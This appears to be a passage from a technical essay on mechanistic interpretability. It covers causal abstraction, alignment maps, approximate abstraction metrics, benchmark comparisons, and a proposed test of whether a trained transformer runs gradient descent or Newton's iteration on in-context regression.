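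For regression, a network known to run a rival algorithm would be a stricter control than a random network. A random network might fail the search simply because it never computes b or S in a usable form, and its failure would give false reassurance. An experimenter testing for gradient descent could instead run the search on Fu and colleagues' construction for Newton's iteration. If some map of the permitted kind makes that network pass, a trained transformer's pass is no evidence for gradient descent over Newton's iteration.

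Testing on new prompts exposed the random Pythia model, but only because the new prompts used different names. No finite test can cover every relevant change. A comment on the LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a simple argument for this. If an algorithm is a valid abstraction of one model on a set of inputs, we can construct another model that behaves identically on those inputs but doesn't fit the abstraction on a further input. Success on the tested prompts therefore supports a claim about other prompts only if we assume something about how the network processes them.

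In regression, the new prompts should at least have different input covariances, since a change in S exposed the rotation in the Newton example. They must also stay in the range where the network predicts well. If a swap fails on labels ten times larger than usual, for instance, the cause might just be the breakdown that Liu and colleagues observed without any swap. The exact non-linear map for the Newton network passes for every S below 10, so no choice of prompts in that range would reveal it.

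#### Fixing the map before the test

Checking b does reveal it. Under gradient descent, inserting w_1 = 3 should leave b at 5, but the map changed the number the network uses as b to 9.44. An experimenter who had already located b with separate swaps and held that location fixed would notice the contradiction.

A stronger precaution is to derive the whole map from a hypothesis rather than from the results of swaps. For example, von Oswald and colleagues' construction fixes what to write in every slot for a given iterate, leaving little to fit except the slots' location and scale. The map also doesn't contain the next gradient step, so if the prediction after the swap is right, the network must have taken that step itself. However, the test covers only one encoding, so a network that runs gradient descent with a different one would fail it.

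The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends a similar approach for language models. It argues that the choice of alignment maps is currently almost unconstrained, and that linguistic theory could supply constraints that experiments can refute.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but don't conclude that causal abstraction is empty. They compare the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that implementing an algorithm is trivial if computation is defined loosely enough. They respond by separating the question of whether a network implements an algorithm from whether saying so explains anything.

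Some researchers are inclined to keep a minimal definition of implementation that permits any invertible translation of the network's state, because such a translation still provides control. For any change to a variable in the algorithm, it gives an intervention on the network that produces the result the algorithm predicts. Interventions on separate variables can also be combined, as they can in the algorithm.

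One of their examples shows how permissive this definition is. A circuit for hierarchical equality computes the left equality, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and copies that answer to its output. It has no variable for the right equality. But comparing the left equality with the final answer recovers the right equality, so under a suitable translation the circuit implements the both-equalities algorithm. To change the left equality in this translation, an experimenter also has to replace the rule by which the circuit computes its answer. Similarly, swapping w_1 in the Newton network has the hidden effect of changing b.

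Geiger, Harding and Icard grant that many people would deny that this circuit really runs the both-equalities algorithm. They attribute this intuition to our standards for explanation. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, as well as account for the behaviour we have already observed. For example, suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the two judgements. If the child uses the both-equalities algorithm, we would expect the child to be able to do the same with arrows in place of faces, provided the child can tell up from down. We have no reason to expect this if the algorithm fits only through a contrived translation.

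Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite experiments by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. This is a practical argument for linear maps, though Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of system and task.

Their distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the problem unsolved for regression. By the minimal definition, the small Newton network implements both gradient descent and Newton's iteration. The two algorithms agree on every prompt, so predictions for new prompts can't show which description explains more, but predictions about an altered network could. Suppose a block of layers changes the base prediction from 0 to 1.8, and the network's design lets an experimenter reapply the block. A second application should give 2.95 under either description.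 A third should give 3.69 if the block takes two gradient steps, or 4.16 if it performs one Newton round.

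## How close must the match be before an algorithm is named?

A trained network will rarely match such a prediction exactly. After the third application it might give 3.75, which is close to the 3.69 predicted for gradient descent and further from the 4.16 predicted for Newton's iteration. Causal abstraction, as defined, either holds or fails, and for a trained network it almost always fails. We therefore need to measure how far a network departs from an algorithm, and to decide how large a departure is acceptable when claiming that the network runs that algorithm.

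### Degrees of abstraction

The same problem arises throughout science. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but very useful for understanding and manipulating them.

One approximate version of causal abstraction sets a tolerance α. For any prompt and any allowed intervention, the network's result, translated into the algorithm's terms, must be within α of the algorithm's result. Setting α = 0 gives the exact definition.

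If some prompts are more probable than others, researchers can use more lenient versions. One averages the distance over prompts for each intervention, then takes the largest average. Another measures how often the distance reaches some limit β, which suits researchers concerned only with serious errors. Geiger and colleagues use a cutoff η on their general score, of which the counterfactual error is one case, to decide whether the algorithm counts as an approximate abstraction. Neither paper fixes a value for α or η. Geiger and colleagues expect the right measure to depend on the use, since safety work might require a perfect match on some kinds of input and a looser one on others.

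The distance also depends on which variables the researcher chooses to count. Beckers and colleagues let a researcher give a variable zero weight if errors in it don't matter. The counterfactual error gives all the weight to the final prediction. For a claim about gradient steps, it makes sense to give the later iterates some weight too. If an experimenter inserts w_1 = 3 into the usual one-dimensional base, the next two iterates should be 3.4 and 3.72. A network that reached the right final answer through other values would not be taking those steps.

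### What an average leaves out

Suppose two networks each undergo 100 swaps, and the algorithm's predictions for these swaps have a variance of 4.

| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the algorithm's prediction | 0.1 on 90 swaps, 2 on the other 10 | 0.64 on all 100 |
| Counterfactual error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Largest distance | 2 | 0.64 |
| Share of distances of 1 or more | 10% | 0% |

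Two networks can match an algorithm equally well on average even if one follows it almost perfectly on most swaps and departs from it badly on the rest, while the other follows it roughly on every swap. We therefore can't tell them apart by the average.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) also argues for looking at the worst inputs. It examines three published circuits in language models, including one for the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier work had mostly measured how well circuits matched the full model on average. The Mary and John circuit failed to reproduce the full model's behaviour on a significant fraction of inputs.

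The worst-case distance tends to grow with the number of swaps tried, and it may have no upper bound when inputs are Gaussian. Beckers and colleagues also point out that abstractions often exist so that we can ignore rare cases. When we set a room to 70°F, we don't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest to get the right average. For regression, it's more useful to report the largest distance found within a stated range of prompts, together with the share of swaps whose distance exceeds some limit.

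Looking at individual swaps can also make two algorithms seem more similar than they are. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that agreement on a single input is very weak evidence of similarity, because two quite different functions can give the same output for one input.

#### Variables that pass by default

Pooling the scores of several variables is riskier than pooling prompts. Suppose a researcher claims that a network runs gradient descent with a preconditioner computed from the prompt, and counts a swap as passed if the output is within 0.1 of the prediction. In 80% of the pairs, the base and source prompts have nearly the same input covariance, so swapping the preconditioner should barely change the output.

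| Variable swapped | Swaps passed | Swaps passed if the swap had no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterate | 98% | 5% |
| Residuals | 98% | 5% |
| Preconditioner | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 92% | 30% |

The results support gradient steps but give no evidence that the preconditioner depends on the prompt. Swapping the preconditioner passes the test only on pairs where a swap with no effect would also pass, and it fails on every pair that could have revealed a dependence. The 92% average obscures this failure and can look like good evidence for the whole algorithm. Reporting each variable separately, next to its no-effect baseline, prevents this mistake. The version of approximate abstraction that averages over prompts and then takes the worst intervention has a similar advantage, because a high score on one variable can't make up for a low score on another.

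### Comparing rivals on the same swaps

If a researcher requires a counterfactual error below 0.05, a network with an error of 0.04 passes and one with an error of 0.06 fails, though they are almost equally good. The choice of cutoff can even reverse a comparison. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares normally and adversarially trained versions of a language model by the size of the circuit needed to reproduce each version's behaviour on the Mary-and-John task. The two circuits are equally large at 85% of the full model's performance, but closer to 100% the normal version needs a much larger one. Yet a measure that averages over circuit sizes favours the normal version, by 0.87 to 0.60, because its small circuits recover more of the full model's performance.

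Comparing how well several algorithms predict the same swaps is more informative. For the same one-dimensional base prompt, four gradient steps and two Newton rounds both predict 2.952. An experimenter swaps either the estimate or the approximate inverse halfway through, using the usual source.

| Variable swapped halfway | Gradient descent predicts | Newton's iteration predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
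| Estimate (4.8 from the source) | 4.872 | 2.952 |
| Approximate inverse (0.32 from the source) | 2.952 | 2.688 |

Suppose a trained network gives 4.5 after the first swap and 2.93 after the second. The first output is 0.37 away from gradient descent's prediction, which would fail a strict cutoff, but it is 1.55 away from the prediction of Newton's iteration. The second output is also much closer to gradient descent. To combine the two results, the experimenter should divide each distance by the gap between the two algorithms' predictions for that swap. Otherwise, the first swap would dominate because its gap is seven times as wide. On this scale, the outputs are 0.19 and 0.08 away from gradient descent's predictions, and 0.81 and 0.92 away from those of Newton's iteration.

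If the network instead gave 4.5 and 2.70, each algorithm would win one swap, which would suggest a hybrid of the kind described earlier.

An algorithm that wins a comparison is only the best of those compared. An output of 3.9 after the first swap would be halfway between the two predictions and support neither, so the report must give each algorithm's own score as well as the gap between them. The comparison should also include alternatives in which the network runs no such algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a network with random weights as the basic comparison, and lists subtler ones, such as resetting a single block of layers, rotating the hidden states at random, or using a partially trained version of the same network. The partially trained version is probably the hardest to beat, because it may already hold much of the information about the prompt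 without running the finished algorithm.

A comparison is fair only if every algorithm has the same freedom in its alignment map. Giving each variable a subspace of the same size doesn't achieve this. With 20-dimensional inputs, gradient descent's iterate needs 20 dimensions and Newton's approximate inverse needs 210. Subspaces of 20 dimensions would therefore be too small for Newton's iteration, while subspaces of 210 would let the search for gradient descent use almost the entire hidden state. It's better to run both searches at a range of sizes, with the same training swaps and the same amount of computation, and report the results at every size. Constants such as step sizes also add freedom, so the experimenter should fit them on one set of prompts and score them on another.

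Reference networks can help an experimenter decide how close the match must be. The experimenter could build a network that runs gradient descent, add noise to its weights until its predictions are as inaccurate as the trained network's, and put it through the same swaps. If it scores 0.04, a trained network at 0.06 does nearly as well as we could expect, and one at 0.3 doesn't. A noisy network that runs Newton's method would show what score the wrong algorithm gets. A trained network's errors may be less random than the added noise, so these references give only a rough scale.

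### Claims that hold for some prompts

Network A, which fails badly on a tenth of its swaps, might still run the algorithm on an identifiable set of prompts. Early work by Geiger and others looked for the largest set of inputs on which the abstraction held perfectly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as total failure. But they also find partial scores hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm could be a mostly correct description of the network or a completely misleading one.

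A 70% success rate for swaps can reflect very different patterns of failure. Suppose an algorithm fits perfectly on 840 of 1,000 inputs, and every swap involving any of the other 160 fails. Then about 70% of swaps succeed (0.84²), and the 840 inputs form a set without failures. If the failures instead fall at random on 30% of all pairs, the largest set without failures contains only about 25 inputs.

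Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to find out what the model had added by each layer. They could swap each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, no partial description worked for all inputs. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two pairwise sums, probably because the model can compute it before it reads the third number.

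Pîslar and colleagues therefore describe such layers with a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into sets and assigns an algorithm to each. For example, the network might start by adding the first two numbers when the first number is at most 3, and by adding the last two when it is between 4 and 6. The model assigns any remaining inputs to a trivial algorithm that goes from the inputs to the total in one step. This algorithm always fits, but it doesn't explain how the network computes the total. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both IIA and coverage, the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. Requiring a higher IIA usually lowers the coverage.

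The procedure first records which pairs of inputs pass the swaps for each algorithm. It then builds a set of inputs for each algorithm, starting with those that pass most often and stopping before interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) falls below the required level. The largest set is assigned to its algorithm, and the search continues with the remaining inputs.

At layer 7 of the adding network, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than any single algorithm when the required IIA was 0.9 or higher. On a second task, evaluating logical formulas with 64 possible inputs, one combination raised coverage at an IIA of 1.0 from at most 50% to 75%, and another raised it from below 50% to 88%. At an IIA of 0.8, single algorithms covered all inputs.

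These gains are hard to judge because the search picks the sets using the same swaps that determine the score. With so few inputs, chance alone could produce similar gains. If each algorithm failed on a random 5% of pairs, the best set for one algorithm would cover roughly half of the 64 inputs, and adding a second algorithm would raise this to roughly four fifths. The true failure rates may well be higher, and then chance would explain less of the gains. A useful control would be to scatter the observed failures at random across the pairs and repeat the search.

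#### Noise and depth in regression

Regression prompts vary continuously, so an experimenter can't assign them to algorithms one by one. The experimenter has to divide them by a measurable property, such as the amount of label noise, the number of examples or the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S. This makes the claim easier to test, because the experimenter can choose the boundary on one set of prompts and check it on another.

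For instance, a network trained on prompts with varying noise might take steps on the plain squared error when the labels are clean and on the ridge loss when they are noisy. A combined model would assign different algorithms to the two cases, but a single algorithm with λ as a variable could describe both, with λ close to zero for clean labels. Swapping λ between a clean and a noisy prompt would help decide between the two descriptions. If the size of the penalty changes smoothly with the inserted value, one algorithm is enough. Pîslar and colleagues' search doesn't include such swaps, since it scores only pairs whose inputs belong to the same set.

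Akyürek and colleagues reported phases across networks with different numbers of layers, so each network needs a separate claim. The method may also change from layer to layer within one network, as the adding network's contents did. In that case, the claim should name the layers as well as the prompts, for example "layers 5 to 9 take gradient steps on prompts with at least 20 examples".

### How alignment methods compare in practice

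Even a true claim will score badly if the method for finding variables is poor. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, hold the proposed algorithm fixed and vary the way of locating its variables. All methods face the same pairs of base and source prompts, and the final evaluation uses a private test set. (A second part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits.)

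In one task, a multiple-choice question, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base labels its choices A to D, the source labels them W to Z, and the right answer in the source is second. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer X.

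The table shows IIA as a percentage, averaged over layers, for four ways of choosing what to swap. In two of them the choice is learned, from the coordinates of the original hidden state for "selected units" and from the features of a sparse autoencoder for "autoencoder features".

| Variable and model | DAS | Selected units | Autoencoder features | Whole hidden state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
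| Answer letter, Llama 3.1 | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 |
| Answer position, Llama 3.1 | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama 3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Carried digit in addition, Gemma 2 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

DAS did best on average in most of the comparisons. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising because only DAS learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. Autoencoder features were generally no better than the original units. Averaging over layers understates how well a method can do, since a network may represent a variable in only some layers. For the answer position in Llama, DAS reached 91% at the best layer.

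The carried digit is the clearest failure, and an average over all the tasks would have concealed it. Llama solves 96% of the additions, but the best layer reaches only 65%, and Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results no better than chance. They suggest that the models may have no variable for the carried digit or may encode it non-linearly. Dalton made a similar suggestion about carries in Olmo.

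For the Mary-and-John sentences, the score is continuous. It is the squared distance between the model's preference for one name over the other and the preference that a fitted algorithm predicts. Swapping whole attention heads gave 2.45 for the repeated name's position and 2.82 for its identity, and DAS reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. The DAS match is closer, but without the score of a swap that does nothing, we can't say whether 2.20 is a good match.

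The benchmark covers less than its task names suggest, because Mueller and colleagues exclude every example on which the model answers the base or source prompt incorrectly. Gemma solves 65% of the addition problems, so its results exclude at least a third of them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a community competition on the same benchmark, which remains open to new methods.

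To name an algorithm, we need the reverse of this design, with the method of alignment held fixed and the algorithms in competition.

### A test for "this network runs gradient descent"

The following test combines the methods and controls discussed so far and is not an established protocol. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) proposes a good standard for judging such tests, which is how likely they are to reveal that a mechanism is absent. To estimate this, an experimenter can apply the whole procedure to networks built to run rival algorithms and count how often those networks pass.

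1. Fix the rivals, the permitted maps and the scores before making any swaps. The rivals should include at least Newton's iteration, GD++ and a swap with no effect. The map should follow from a stated encoding, such as regression residuals at the example tokens, and leave only the location and scale to fit. Suppose the experimenter has to loosen the map later, or finds that a constructed Newton network also passes. The map may still provide a way of controlling the network's output, but it no longer supports gradient descent over Newton's iteration.

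2. Choose swaps for which the rivals' predictions differ by much more than the network's ordinary error. An early iterate is suitable, while the moment vector isn't. If the network passes only swaps on which the rivals agree, we can still say that it forms an estimate of w from the examples and applies it to the query.

3. Swap every variable that the claim names, first separately and then together. Beckers and colleagues note that it can take a joint intervention to distinguish two models. In the earlier GD++ example, inserting the source's iterate changes the prediction from 1.648 to 3.324, and inserting its input transformation changes it to 1.512. Adding up the two changes would give 3.188, but GD++ predicts 3.256 for the joint swap, because the transformation scales a gradient that is now smaller. For plain gradient descent, the variables are the iterates and either the residuals or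 the sums S and b. If the iterates pass and the residuals fail, the network may compute the gradient as b − S w_k, and gradient descent survives if swaps of S and b also pass. If neither version passes in full, the surviving claim is that the network refines its estimate in steps, by an unknown rule. If swaps succeed only in the later layers, the claim shrinks to those layers.

4. Test the same map, without refitting it, on new prompts and then on prompts with different covariances, noise levels and lengths. The network should also share the algorithm's mistakes, such as gradient descent's overshooting on larger inputs. If the swaps fail on new prompts of the familiar kind, the map has probably overfitted, and we are left with the claim that the predictions agree. If they fail only on the changed prompts, the claim holds for the training distribution, or for whatever range the experimenter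 can mark out in advance and confirm.

5. Repeat the test on networks trained from different random seeds. If only some of them pass, the claim applies to those networks and not to this kind of training in general. Even a perfect record is weaker than it looks when there are few networks. If five out of five pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, and if ten out of ten pass, it could be 26%.
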